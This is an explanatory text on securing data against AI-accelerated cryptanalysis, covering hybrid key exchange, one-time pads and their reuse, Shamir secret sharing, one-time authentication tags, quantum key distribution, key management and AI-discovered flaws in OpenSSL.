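Elliptic curves rank near the bottom because of Shor's algorithm, but in December 2026 people also began to suspect that they were vulnerable to attacks run on ordinary computers. Two days after Anthropic's lattice papers, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies didn't name the systems, and said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

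In its accompanying guidance, the NSA tells operators to look for several algorithms, including all elliptic curves except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit curves, which protect much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He reasons that the attack must run on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would be a threat only with much better quantum hardware, and the agencies didn't mention any. RSA isn't on the list, and the NSA accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap.

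At least part of the list has a more innocent explanation. Garrett (2026) notes in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA usually approves only one algorithm in each family, so leaving one out doesn't mean it is insecure. Still, Britain's cyber security agency confirmed that the discovery concerns algorithms now in use. Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, quotes the agency's chief technology officer as saying there was "no immediate threat".

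Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* describes an unreviewed October preprint, by researchers in Bochum, that builds on the claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The preprint's algorithm solves the discrete logarithm problem on b-bit curves in time 2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)). For b = 256, the best older method needs about 2^128 operations. At that size (log₂ b)^(1/4) is only about 1.7, so whether the new algorithm is faster depends on the constant hidden in the O. The preprint doesn't estimate the number of operations for any real curve, and published research doesn't settle the question.

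For a secret that must last 25 years, the uncertainty barely affects the decision, because a quantum computer might break the curve in that time anyway. The uncertainty matters more for records the hospital has already sent. If the stronger reading is right, a state that saved them may be able to decrypt them without waiting for a quantum computer.

### Combining two schemes

An owner who doesn't fully trust any one public-key scheme can use two. A hybrid key exchange runs both and derives one key from the two results, so an adversary has to break both. The most common hybrid on the web is X25519MLKEM768, which a browser and server can use when they connect.

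1. The browser generates an elliptic-curve key pair and an ML-KEM key pair, and sends both public keys, 1,216 bytes in all.
2. The server generates its own elliptic-curve key pair and combines its private key with the browser's public key. This gives the first shared secret, s₁.
3. The server picks a second secret, s₂, by running ML-KEM with the browser's other public key, which also produces a ciphertext that only the browser can open.
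4. The server sends back its elliptic-curve public key and the ML-KEM ciphertext, 1,120 bytes in all.
5. The browser calculates s₁ from its own private key and the server's public key, and decrypts the ciphertext to get s₂.
6. Both sides put s₂ and s₁ one after the other and feed them into a key derivation function, together with a digest of the messages they have exchanged. The output supplies the symmetric keys that encrypt the data.

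A key derivation function is a hash-based procedure whose output looks random to anyone missing a large enough part of the input. An adversary that breaks the elliptic curve learns s₁ but still has to guess the 256 bits of s₂, and one that breaks only ML-KEM still has to guess s₁. Including the digest ties the keys to this particular exchange, so if an attacker alters a message in transit, the two sides derive different keys.

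The elliptic curve adds 32 bytes in each direction and a fraction of a millisecond. Firefox has supported the hybrid since October 2024, and 52% of its secure connections now use post-quantum encryption. Most of the rest go to servers that don't yet offer it.

Combining two schemes adds protection only if one can fail without the other. X25519 uses a 256-bit curve, so a quantum computer, or the attack that Valsorda suspects, would break it and leave ML-KEM as the hybrid's only protection. CIRG therefore encourages hybrids whose parts have different mathematical foundations. The hospital could combine ML-KEM-1024 with HQC or the largest FrodoKEM, so that two quantum-resistant schemes protect its records. Even FrodoKEM would add only about 43 kilobytes to each connection, which is small beside a single X-ray image. However, few products support such combinations.

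### Should everyone use hybrids?

Bernstein argues for keeping the elliptic curve in a hybrid. He compares it to a seat belt, because it adds almost no overhead and helps if something else goes wrong. His strongest evidence is that ML-KEM's reference code needed three rounds of emergency patches for timing attacks, in which an adversary learns secrets from how long a computation takes. Most other ML-KEM libraries needed patches for one of these attacks. New code will have more such bugs, while programmers have had two decades to fix the elliptic-curve code. He also doubts the reassurances about ML-KEM's mathematics, partly because a paper from February 2026 claims to reduce the work of an attack by a few bits by using ML-KEM's structure.

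Bernstein was writing during a dispute over internet standards. In June 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force was deciding whether to publish a specification for using ML-KEM alone in web encryption. Supporters replied that the risk wasn't severe, since they knew of no attack that exploited ML-KEM's structure to do better than attacks that ignore it. Bernstein objected that purchasing managers would treat publication as an endorsement, whatever the document's formal status.

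The NSA long preferred a single scheme, and its list of approved algorithms for national security systems includes ML-KEM on its own. The main argument for this is simplicity. A hybrid gives developers twice as many parts to write, test and certify, and a mistake in joining them could weaken both. Organizations would also have to migrate twice, first to the hybrid and later to the new scheme alone, once quantum computers have made the old part useless. The French and German agencies weighed the same considerations differently and recommended hybrids.

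In its December guidance, the NSA told operators who need a hybrid how to configure one. Valsorda reads this as a sign of how much the agency wants people to move, because browsers and servers already widely support the hybrid. He also thinks the guidance makes it more likely that the agency had opposed hybrids for simplicity, as it claimed.

For ordinary web traffic, Bernstein has the better argument in favoring hybrids. The software already exists, the overhead is tiny, and a bug in ML-KEM code is far more likely than an error in the few lines that join the two secrets. After the December news, elliptic curves, the older part that he wanted to keep, may be the part that weakened first. But this also supports hybrids, since anyone who had used only elliptic curves until ML-KEM seemed fully proven would now have no protection. The case for a single scheme is stronger for small devices with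 little memory and for closed systems whose owner can replace every part at once.

### If public-key encryption fails altogether

A hybrid does not help if every public-key scheme is broken. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, which differ in what kinds of hard problems exist. Nobody knows which one we live in. The important difference is whether one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can reverse on random inputs.

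| World | What is true there | What works |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is possible | All the tools above |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption is impossible | Symmetric encryption, signatures, commitments |
| Pessiland | Some problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | No encryption with short keys |
| Heuristica | Hard cases exist, but they almost never turn up | No encryption with short keys |
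| Algorithmica | Finding solutions is about as easy as checking them | No encryption with short keys |

On Cryptography Engineering, Matthew Green mentions Minicrypt among the cases where AI progress on cryptanalysis would be bad news for the move to new public-key schemes. In Minicrypt, signatures would still work because they can be built from any one-way function, as SLH-DSA illustrates. But strangers could no longer agree on a key over an open line, so people would have to share keys beforehand. Mobile phones already do this, with a secret key in each SIM card that the operator also holds. A hospital with 1,000 staff would need 499,500 keys to give every pair its own. A central server that shares one key with each person would need only 1,000, but whoever controls the server could read everything.

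Strangers would still have one weak option, a key exchange that Ralph Merkle designed in the 1970s. Two people each do n units of work, and an eavesdropper needs about n². With a good hash function and n = 2^40, a graphics card that computes 10^10 hashes a second would finish one person's work in about two minutes. The eavesdropper would need 2^80 hashes. At a thousand operations per hash, that is about 10^27 operations, on the scale of the largest AI training runs, so the method would keep out a thief but perhaps not a large AI company. In 2009 Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody proved that no scheme that uses the hash function as a black box can do fundamentally better.

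In the last three worlds, there is no secure encryption with short keys, and signatures and commitments fail too. Only physical protection and information-theoretic methods such as one-time pads remain.

The five worlds describe how work grows as problems get larger, so they don't determine what happens at a particular key length. Knodel points out that even a proof that P equals NP would matter to cryptography only if it led to efficient enough methods. An algorithm that took n^100 steps would count as efficient in theory but would be useless for breaking a 256-bit key. AI research may show that we aren't in the world we hoped for, though it can't change which world we are in.

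### Preparing to switch

Since any of these choices could turn out wrong, the owner should be able to change them quickly. Engineers call this algorithm agility. It shortens the migration time, the only term in Mosca's inequality that the owner can do much about.

The first step, as in the NSA's six-step guidance, is to inventory every place where the organization uses cryptography, including certificates, backups, software updates and devices. Each entry should list the algorithm, the key length, how long the data must stay secret and who can change the settings. Equipment that can't be upgraded needs its own plan, and the NSA wants operators to isolate and monitor it.

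Programs should read the names of their algorithms from one central setting, so that nobody has to rewrite the programs to change an algorithm. The hospital can make stored data easier to update too, by encrypting each record under its own random AES-256 key and encrypting that key under a master scheme that it can replace. To change the master scheme, it re-encrypts only the 32-byte keys, which for a million records total 32 megabytes, instead of many terabytes of records. If AES itself were in doubt, the hospital would have to re-encrypt the records as well.

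Agility also creates a risk, because an attacker may be able to trick both sides of a connection into using an old algorithm if the server still accepts it. A switch is therefore complete only when the old algorithm is disabled. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported weak keys left over from 1990s export rules, and that an attacker could force connections to use them.

The third part is a yearly rehearsal, in which the organization can move a test system to a different algorithm and time the move, so that it measures migration time instead of guessing. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, whose author advises companies on this, says that most of his clients would need years to change a cryptographic setting everywhere, and that some of their hardware could never change.

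Practice has helped web browsers retire old cryptography faster. Google took almost two and a half years to retire the hash function SHA-1 from web certificates, according to Xataka's *Chrome da solo tres meses para retirar una pieza*. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* allows just over three months for the latest change. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will reject websites whose certificates depend on an issuer with a key on the 256-bit curve P-256. About one in four unexpired web certificates depend on such issuers, according to Hurst (2026) in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, but nearly all of them expire before the deadline. Most sites will get a replacement at their next routine renewal, so their owners may never notice.

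CIRG recommends designing systems so that individual schemes can be replaced quickly, but it advises against waiting for better schemes before leaving RSA and elliptic curves. A quantum computer would need far fewer resources to break RSA and elliptic curves than to carry out the November attack. NIST (2026) likewise remains confident in its post-quantum standards and urges organizations to move to them faster.

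The group also wants NIST and other bodies to standardize more public-key schemes with different designs, even if they are less efficient, because being able to switch algorithms is of little use without another one to switch to. It asks AI companies to report which schemes their models failed to break and how much effort went into trying. The public now hears mostly about successful attacks, so an owner can't tell whether a scheme has withstood a $100,000 search or nobody has tried to break it.

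## Using one-time pads and secret sharing when no assumption is acceptable

A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message, which the two parties use once and then destroy. Someone may one day find an algorithm that breaks AES or ML-KEM, but no algorithm can break a one-time pad, because every message of the right length fits the ciphertext equally well.

The one-time pad grew out of a telegraph machine that Gilbert Vernam patented in 1919. Ekerå and Terelius (2008), in *Automatic solution in depth of one time pads*, recount that the machine combined a message tape with a key tape. Vernam first thought he could glue the ends of a short key tape together and let it repeat, then tried two loops of different lengths running in parallel. Joseph Mauborgne, a US Army major, showed how to break that version too. He and William Friedman proposed a fresh random key for every message, and Shannon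 published a proof of this scheme's secrecy in 1949.

### Why no adversary can read it

The pad works on letters as well as bits. The sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, adds each letter of the pad to the matching letter of the message, and subtracts 26 from any sum above 25. For example, a hospital might encrypt the test result BENIGN with the random pad QXMPVJ. The first letter is B + Q = 1 + 16 = 17, which is R, and the whole ciphertext is RBZXBW. The recipient subtracts the pad to get the message back.

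An adversary could try all 26^6 pads, about 309 million. The pad PBMVXF decrypts the same ciphertext to CANCER, and the remaining pads produce every other six-letter string, once each. The hospital was just as likely to draw PBMVXF as QXMPVJ, so the ciphertext gives the adversary no reason to prefer one reading to the other.

The general proof is equally short. For any message m and ciphertext c of the same length, exactly one pad turns m into c, namely k = c − m. If there are N possible pads, all equally likely, then

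Pr[c | m] = 1/N for every m

Because this probability is the same for every message, the overall probability of c is also 1/N. Bayes' rule then gives

Pr[m | c] = Pr[c | m] × Pr[m] / Pr[c] = Pr[m]

Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* defines perfect secrecy to mean that seeing the ciphertext doesn't change the probability of any message. The proof that the one-time pad meets this definition puts no limit on the adversary's computing power and doesn't assume that any problem is hard to solve. In the indistinguishability game, if the challenger uses a fresh pad for each encryption, every adversary's advantage is exactly zero.

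### How much key it takes

Shannon also proved that no cipher can give perfect secrecy with less key. Take any ciphertext. Every message must still be possible, so for each message there must be a key that decrypts the ciphertext to it. A single key can't decrypt it to two different messages, so there must be at least as many keys as messages. In terms of Shannon entropy, H, the rule is

H(key) ≥ H(message)

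This explains why Vernam's two loops failed. Loops of 1,000 and 999 characters produce a key that repeats only after 999,000 characters, but together they contain just 1,999 random characters. The same limit applies to any program that stretches a short key into a long one. A terabyte of pad generated from a 128-bit seed is one of only 2^128 possible pads, so it provides only the computational security of an ordinary cipher. An operating system's random number generator usually works this way too. Someone who wants the full guarantee has to collect the pad from a physical source, such as electronic noise, and trust the device that measures it.

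A very small message needs only a small key. Shannon's example is a reply that can only be "yes" or "no", which one random bit hides completely. Compressing a message before encrypting it can also shorten the key, and English is so redundant that a perfect compressor would shorten it more than fivefold. But the compressed length depends on the message's content, and the adversary can see that length.

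Storing a pad is now cheap. Someone who sends 10,000 characters a day would take about 270,000 years to use up a one-terabyte pad, but a hospital that sends a terabyte of scans every week would need a new disk every week. Delivery is harder, because both parties need the same pad and nobody else may copy it on the way. Each pair of correspondents also needs its own pad.

A one-time pad lets two people exchange keys while they have a safe way to do it and send messages later, when they have only an open line. If they meet in January, they can exchange a disk of pads and use it all year. For strangers on the internet, who have no safe way to exchange pads, Schneier is right in *Matt Blaze on OTP Radio Stations* that a pad turns a message-security problem into "a just-as-difficult key distribution problem".

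After each message, both parties have to destroy the part of the pad they used. Otherwise, an adversary that saved the ciphertext could steal the old pad years later and read the message. Cipher Machines and Cryptology, a website by Dirk Rijmenants, lists destroying used pads among the conditions for an unbreakable pad, along with limiting the pad to two copies in most cases.

### What happens when someone reuses a pad

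Suppose the hospital uses the pad QXMPVJ again to send CANCER for a second patient. The new ciphertext is SXZRZA. The adversary can subtract one ciphertext from the other, which removes the pad:

c₁ − c₂ = (m₁ + k) − (m₂ + k) = m₁ − m₂

Now the adversary can check guesses. If it guesses BENIGN for the first message, the difference gives CANCER for the second. If it guesses NORMAL, the second message comes out as OKRGYP, so the guess is probably wrong. Ekerå and Terelius prove that the difference contains all the information that the two ciphertexts contain about the messages.

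The calculation behind the unicity distance also shows why this works on longer texts. At 1.5 bits per letter, there are about 2^(3n) meaningful pairs of n-letter messages, and a wrong pair has the right difference with a probability of about 2^(−4.7n). The expected number of wrong pairs that fit is 2^(3n) × 2^(−4.7n) = 2^(−1.7n), which quickly falls towards zero as n grows. If the texts are long, an adversary can use an imperfect model of English, as long as it averages fewer than 2.35 bits per letter, half of 4.7.

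Joshua Mason and colleagues published an automatic method in 2006, and Ekerå and Terelius implemented and extended it. The program works through the two texts one character at a time. At each step it extends every candidate pair with each possible character, scores the results by how often such short strings occur in ordinary text, and keeps only the best few hundred pairs. The program recovered about 97% to 99% of characters, depending on the texts.

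In one test, the researchers combined a telegram from the American Civil War with one about the sinking of the Titanic. The program, trained on five books by Dickens (about 3 megabytes of text), got 106 of 107 characters right. Its one error was "citanic", since the ship's name doesn't appear in those books. It did worst on a 1,000-character passage of *Crime and Punishment* with 214 characters of Russian names, getting 62 or 82 characters wrong, depending on how the researchers combined the texts.

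A modern language model can recognize the names Titanic and Raskolnikov, so it should make fewer such mistakes. It could also search for the original texts. In *two time pad*, Janée (2009) used six-letter statistics and separated two literary passages only roughly, but a web search for phrases from the output identified both books, one by Thomas Hardy and one by Charles Darwin.

Venona, a US project to read Soviet intelligence telegrams, exploited the best-known failure of one-time pads in practice. According to the NSA's *Venona Story*, Soviet clerks replaced words with numbers from a codebook and then added random numbers from a pad. The center that produced the pads apparently reused some pages. Analysts at Arlington Hall, a US Army codebreaking site, found the first weakness in 1943. They had to remove the pad numbers and then work out the codebook. They translated about 3,000 messages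 before the project ended in 1980.

How much the Americans could read depended largely on how many pages the center had reused. They could read 49% of the messages that the KGB's New York office sent to Moscow in 1944, 15% of those from 1943, and only 1.8% of those from 1942, when there were few duplicate pages. Passages encrypted with pages used only once remained unreadable after 37 years of work. Soviet spies, one of them inside Arlington Hall, told Moscow about the project, but Moscow couldn't take back telegrams that the Americans had already copied.

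Developers of ordinary software have made the same mistake. Many ciphers stretch a short key into a long keystream and add it to the message as if it were a pad, so using a keystream twice is just as harmful as reusing a pad. Ekerå and Terelius describe how Microsoft Office 2002 reused the keystream when someone edited and saved an encrypted document. WEP, an early standard for wireless networks, allowed only 2^24 starting values, so a device that picked them at random was likely to repeat one after about 4,000 packets.

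### Splitting a secret into shares

A one-time pad doesn't help much with data that stays in one place. A hospital that encrypts a terabyte of records must then protect a pad that is also a terabyte long. The pad helps only if the hospital stores it away from the ciphertext, so that a thief has to steal both. If the hospital loses either one, it can't recover the records.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) gives a method that guards against both theft and loss. It divides a secret into n shares so that any k of them recover the secret, while k − 1 reveal nothing about it. For k = 2 the method uses a straight line, since it takes two points to determine a line.

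Suppose the secret is 42 and there are three holders. All arithmetic is modulo 101, a prime larger than the secret.

1. The owner picks a random slope from 0 to 100, say 17. The line is 42 + 17x, and its value at x = 0 is the secret.
2. The first holder gets the value at x = 1, which is 59. The second gets 76 and the third gets 93.
3. The owner destroys the slope and any other copies of the secret.
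4. To recover the secret from the first two shares, the holders subtract to get the slope, 76 − 59 = 17, and then go back one step, 59 − 17 = 42.

The other pairs of shares also give the secret. The second and third differ by 17, so the secret is 76 − 2 × 17 = 42. The first and third differ by 34 over two steps, so the slope is again 17 and the secret is 59 − 17 = 42.

A single share reveals nothing about the secret. Someone who holds only the share 59 knows that secret + slope = 59 modulo 101. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 59. If it were 100, the slope would be 60, because 100 + 60 = 160 and 160 − 101 = 59. Each of the 101 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the owner picked the slope at random, so every secret remains as likely as before. This is the same proof as for the one-time pad, with the slope as the pad. With ordinary arithmetic and a positive slope, the share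 would reveal that the secret is smaller than 59.

A threshold of three uses a random parabola instead of a line, because three points determine a parabola. A threshold of k uses a random polynomial of degree k − 1. To share a 128-bit key, the owner uses a prime slightly above 2^128. With five shares and a threshold of three, the owner can lose any two shares and still recover the key, and the key stays secret if an adversary steals any two. By comparison, in a puzzle Shamir cites, letting any six of eleven scientists open a cabinet together would take 462 mechanical locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

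Each share is as long as the secret, so sharing a terabyte of records among five holders takes five terabytes. Encrypting the records and sharing only the key takes much less storage, but then the records' secrecy depends on the cipher again.

### When one system can reach two holders

Shamir's proof applies only if an attacker can read fewer than two shares. An AI system that can read two of the three can compute 42 as easily as the holders can. The scheme protects the secret no better than a single copy would if two holders give the same AI assistant access to their files or keep their shares with the same cloud company. The same is true if they run the same browser and one attack works on both computers.

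The threshold therefore has to be higher than the number of shares that any one system could plausibly reach. The owner of a secret could use five shares with a threshold of three, keep two of them on paper, and make sure that the other three don't all depend on the same software or company. Shares on paper are useful here because a model can't read them unless someone types or photographs them. (How an organization should divide its keys among its staff is a separate question from the mathematics.)

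An adversary may also collect one share this year and another the next. To guard against this, Shamir suggests changing the line from time to time without changing the secret. The owner can pick a random line through zero, say 33x, and have the holders add its values, 33, 66 and 99, to their shares. The new shares are 92, 41 and 91, which lie on the line 42 + 50x. An adversary that combined the first old share, 59, with the second new one, 41, would get 77 instead of 42. The holders have to delete their old shares, since two of those still reveal the secret.

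Adding the shares of two secrets gives shares of their sum, which is a starting point for computing on data that nobody can read. But whenever holders combine enough shares on one computer, that computer can reconstruct the secret.

### Detecting alterations

A pad hides a message but doesn't stop anyone from changing it. An adversary that correctly guesses that RBZXBW stands for BENIGN can add the difference between CANCER and BENIGN to the ciphertext without having seen the pad. This produces SXZRZA, which the recipient decrypts to CANCER. A shareholder can likewise change a recovered secret from 42 to 41 by submitting 77 instead of 76.

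*A Practical Attack on the MIFARE Classic* (2008) demonstrates a keystream-reuse attack on a widely used chip card. The card's random number generator was so weak that the attackers could make the card repeat a keystream. They worked out parts of that keystream from messages they already knew, then read and changed the card's contents without finding the key.

To detect changes, the sender can attach a tag that only someone with the key can compute. The simplest tag that needs no unproven assumption uses two secret random numbers, a and b, modulo a prime p:

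tag = a × m + b

With p = 101, a = 30 and b = 8, a dose of 5 milligrams gets the tag 30 × 5 + 8 = 158, which is 57 modulo 101. An adversary that wants to change the dose to 50 has to supply the tag 94. For every possible a, exactly one b fits the message and tag it has seen, so all 101 values of a are still equally likely. The right tag for the new dose is 57 + 45a modulo 101, which is different for each a. The adversary therefore has a 1 in 101 chance of guessing the tag, whatever its computing power. With a prime near 2^128, the chance is about 1 in 2^128.

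The parties can use the pair a and b only once, because two messages and their tags give two equations, enough to solve for both numbers. But unlike a pad, the key doesn't have to grow with the message. The sender can cut a long message into L blocks and compute

tag = b + a × m₁ + a² × m₂ + … + a^L × m_L

A forged message of the same length passes only if a solves an equation of degree L. Such an equation has at most L solutions, so the chance of a successful forgery is at most L/p. For a one-gigabyte message, which has about 2^26 blocks of 16 bytes, and a 32-byte key, that is at most about 1 in 2^102. The sender should tag the ciphertext together with a message number, so that the recipient also notices if an adversary repeats or reorders messages.

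### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution delivers a random key over a link that carries single particles of light. In the first protocol, which Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published in 1984, the sender encodes each random bit in one of two ways, chosen at random. The receiver measures each particle in one of the same two ways, also chosen at random. The sender and receiver then announce which ways they used, but not the bits, and keep the bits where their choices matched.

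An eavesdropper can't copy a particle and has to guess how to measure it. About half the guesses are wrong, and a wrong guess disturbs the particle so that the receiver gets the wrong bit half the time. Measuring every particle therefore causes errors in about a quarter of the kept bits, which the two parties notice when they compare a sample. If the error rate is low enough, they compress the remaining bits into a shorter string to remove whatever the eavesdropper may have learned, and use that string as a key.

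Advocates of quantum key distribution say that the secrecy of the key depends on the laws of physics, not on the difficulty of a mathematical problem. It also depends on the equipment behaving as the security proof assumes. The two parties also have to authenticate their announcements, or an adversary could impersonate each to the other. If they authenticate with one-time tags, they need a short shared key to begin with, so the method lengthens an existing secret.

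The NSA considers quantum-resistant algorithms cheaper and easier to maintain than quantum key distribution (QKD), and warns that an attacker can cut off the supply of keys by disturbing the link. Britain's cyber security agency doesn't endorse QKD for government or military use. *Applicability of QKD* (2023), by the company Terra Quantum, replies that protocols can tolerate more noise, that networks can route keys over several fibers, and that other communication links can be blocked too. The physicists Renato Renner and Ramona Wolf also dispute the NSA's objections in *The debate over QKD* (2023).

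The NSA's cost comparison is convincing for most users, but it doesn't help someone who won't accept any unproven assumption, because the cheaper algorithms rest on one. For that person, the main alternative to the link is a courier carrying a disk. A link that produced a million key bits a second would take a year to deliver about four terabytes, which fit on one disk. The link has an advantage where couriers are slow or easy to bribe. It can also supply keys just before use, so there is no large stock of pad to steal.

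### When these tools are worth the cost

Shannon thought perfect secrecy suited correspondence "between the highest levels of command" and cases with few possible messages. The Moscow–Washington hotline used one-time pads. In such cases, two known parties can exchange pads in person, they send little text, and breaking the encryption decades later could still do serious harm.

Few other owners gain much from a pad. If two parties can meet to exchange one, they can also exchange a 256-bit AES key, which lets them send far more data than a pad would. Nobody is close to breaking AES, and the parties are more likely to mishandle the pad than to see AES fail. Soviet intelligence mishandled its pads even though it had a professional organization to make them. A careful owner can use both, encrypting first with AES-256 and then with the pad. If someone reuses a page of the pad, the adversary still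 has to break AES.

Secret sharing is worth using much more often than a one-time pad, because the secret is usually a 32-byte key and each share is the same size. It suits backup keys, which people rarely need but must not lose.

None of these tools protects the computers at either end. A model that can read the hospital's screen sees BENIGN before anyone encrypts it, and one that can read its disk can copy the unused pad. An observer can also see how long a message is and that someone sent it. Shannon suggested hiding whether there was anything to report by sending an encrypted blank when there wasn't. If the hospital sends exactly 1,000 characters every hour, filling unused space with blanks before encrypting, an observer learns nothing from length or timing. This would use less than 9 megabytes of pad a year.

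## Keeping keys and plaintext out of the system's reach

Encryption hides data from an AI system only while the system has neither the key nor the plaintext. People often give up this protection for convenience. In Observer's *Signal Chief Meredith Whittaker Sounds Alarm On Agentic A.I.’s Privacy Threat* (2025), Whittaker, who heads the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, describes an agent that books a restaurant for a group of friends. It needs access to the user's calendar, credit card, browser, contacts and messaging apps. Signal encrypts each message before it leaves the phone, so nobody on the network can read it, but an agent that can open the app sees the same text as the phone's owner.

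### The life of a key

To follow the rule, an owner has to know where every copy of the key is, from when a computer generates it until the last copy is gone. A different failure is common at each stage.

| Stage | Usual failure | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A program derives the key from a predictable starting value | Use the operating system's cryptographic random number generator |
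| Storage | Someone saves the key next to the ciphertext or in a program's source code | Keep it on separate hardware that the AI system can't reach |
| Use | A program leaves the key in its memory or writes it to a log | Decrypt on a device that never releases the key |
| Backup | The backup is easier to reach than the original, or nobody made one | Split the backup among several holders by secret sharing |
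| Destruction | Someone deletes the key, but old backups still contain it | Record every copy when making it |

AI coding assistants make it more likely that a stored key will be exposed, because they may read every file in a project folder, including a settings file that contains the key.

Data is hardest to protect while it is in use, because decrypting it requires something to hold the key in readable form. Banks and large companies often use a hardware security module, a sealed device that keeps the key inside, accepts ciphertexts and returns plaintexts. An AI system that takes over a computer connected to the module can't copy the key, but it can ask the module to decrypt records. A limit on requests therefore matters as much as the sealed case. If a hospital's module decrypts at most 100 records an hour, an intruder who stays for five hours can decrypt only 500 of the hospital's million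 records, whereas a copy of the key would let the intruder decrypt them all.

If each record is encrypted with its own key, the hospital can make one record unreadable in every backup by destroying that key. This works only if no copy of the key survives and nobody has already decrypted the record.

### What AI systems have found in cryptographic libraries

Even a well-stored key passes through software whenever someone uses it. Most programmers leave the cryptography to a shared library of code. OpenSSL is one of the most widely used, and AI systems have become very good at finding mistakes in it.

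*OpenSSL Security Advisory* (Mraz, 2026) lists 12 flaws that the project fixed on 27 January 2026 and credits staff of AISLE, a security company, with reporting them. AISLE (2026) says that its AI system discovered all 12 and its researchers then validated them. The maintainers confirm who reported the flaws, but only the company can know how it found them. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's claim to have found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws registered under 2025 numbers.

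| OpenSSL advisory, 2026 | Flaws and the maintainers' ratings | Reported by AISLE, Anthropic or a partner |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 12: 1 High, 1 Moderate, 10 Low | All 12 |
| 7 April | 7: none above Moderate | At least 5 |
| 9 June | 1 High, 5 Moderate, the rest Low | 4 of the 6 rated High or Moderate |

The April figure of five comes from AISLE itself, in Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*. Help Net Security's *OpenSSL 3.6.2 lands with eight CVE fixes* (2026) gives Moderate as the worst rating. For June, OpenSSL (2026) credits the reporter of the one High flaw as working "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research".

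There still seem to be more flaws to find. *High-Severity Vulnerabilities Patched in OpenSSL, WolfSSL* (Kovacs, 2026) reports about a dozen more in each library in late September, some of high severity. Linuxiac's *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports another 16 on 1 December, including one that let a connection bypass the check of a server's name.

The OpenSSL maintainers' ratings are a better guide to the danger than the finders' headlines because they take account of how programs normally use the code. AISLE gives one April flaw a score of 9.1 on a common ten-point scale, while OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* rates it Low. The flaw lets a program read up to 15 bytes past the data it should read, but only with one way of using AES on certain processors.

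Most of the flaws can only crash a program. The more serious ones corrupt its memory in ways that might let an attacker run code inside it, where the keys are. A few expose plaintext directly. In one January flaw, a function that encrypts in 16-byte blocks could skip the last, incomplete block. A 100-byte message has six full blocks, so its last four bytes would stay readable. In a June flaw, another function ignored the fresh value that the program supplied for each message, so the same message under the same key always gave the same ciphertext. That lets an attacker win the indistinguishability game. Both flaws concern OCB, a way of using AES that web encryption doesn't use, and both affect only programs that call unusual functions.

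Several people often find the same flaw at about the same time. Four people reported one of the June flaws to OpenSSL between 12 March and 28 May, and three reported another within two weeks. In August, OpenSSL credited three separate reports of one flaw, all made within three weeks. If defenders keep finding the same mistakes, an attacker with similar tools can probably find them too. Owners should install updates as soon as they appear, especially because a model can use a published fix to find the flaw.

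None of this shows a weakness in the ciphers themselves. Anthropic likewise attributes the flaws that Claude found in several major cryptographic libraries to programmers' errors, and distinguishes them from its later results on the mathematics of HAWK and AES.

### Verified code and what the proofs leave out

None of the eight flaws that OpenSSL rated High or Moderate in January and June affected its FIPS modules, the small part of the library that holds algorithms approved under a US government standard. Seven of the eight were in code that reads files, messages or network traffic, and the other was in OCB, an encryption mode. So an owner can remove much of the risk by keeping the code that handles keys in a small, separate library, which is also easier to prove correct.

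Such a proof is called formal verification. Someone writes in mathematical language what the program must do, then proves that it does so for every possible input. Testing can't achieve this, because even a billion tests of a function that takes a 32-byte key cover only about one in 10^68 of the possible keys.

Large companies now apply the method to widely used code. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes verified code for Microsoft's SymCrypt library. The code is written in Rust, which prevents most memory errors, and the parts for ML-KEM and the hash function SHA-3 are public along with their proofs. Apple is verifying its corecrypto library, which runs on more than 2.5 billion devices. A critical bug in corecrypto could endanger every app that relies on it, so Apple is cautious about adding new code.

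A protocol can be badly designed even if the library it uses is correct, so researchers also verify how the parts work together. In Signal's protocol, for example, each message gets a new key, and nobody should be able to work out earlier keys from it. The two phones also regularly mix in fresh secrets, so a thief who copies the keys once should later lose access. Bhargavan (2025), in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, describes how his company, Cryspen, helped analyze both the design and the code of a quantum-resistant addition to this protocol. Signal repeats the verification whenever a developer submits a change, according to iTnews' *Comms app Signal adds quantum-proof encryption protocol layer*.

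In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a much larger proof, which AI agents had helped write in four weeks. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human researchers and models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and experts reviewed every one. Agents running on Google's Gemini then wrote the proofs in Lean, the proof-checking language that Anthropic used for its lattice papers. The agents also flagged about 1% of the material for human review.

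The proof covers libsignal, Signal's encryption library, in the compiled form a processor runs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, about 1.2 million lines of Lean address the protocol's security, and another 5.3 million address whether the compiled instructions carry out the protocol. The researchers found no new flaws in the parts they examined. As a test, they put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved each altered version insecure.

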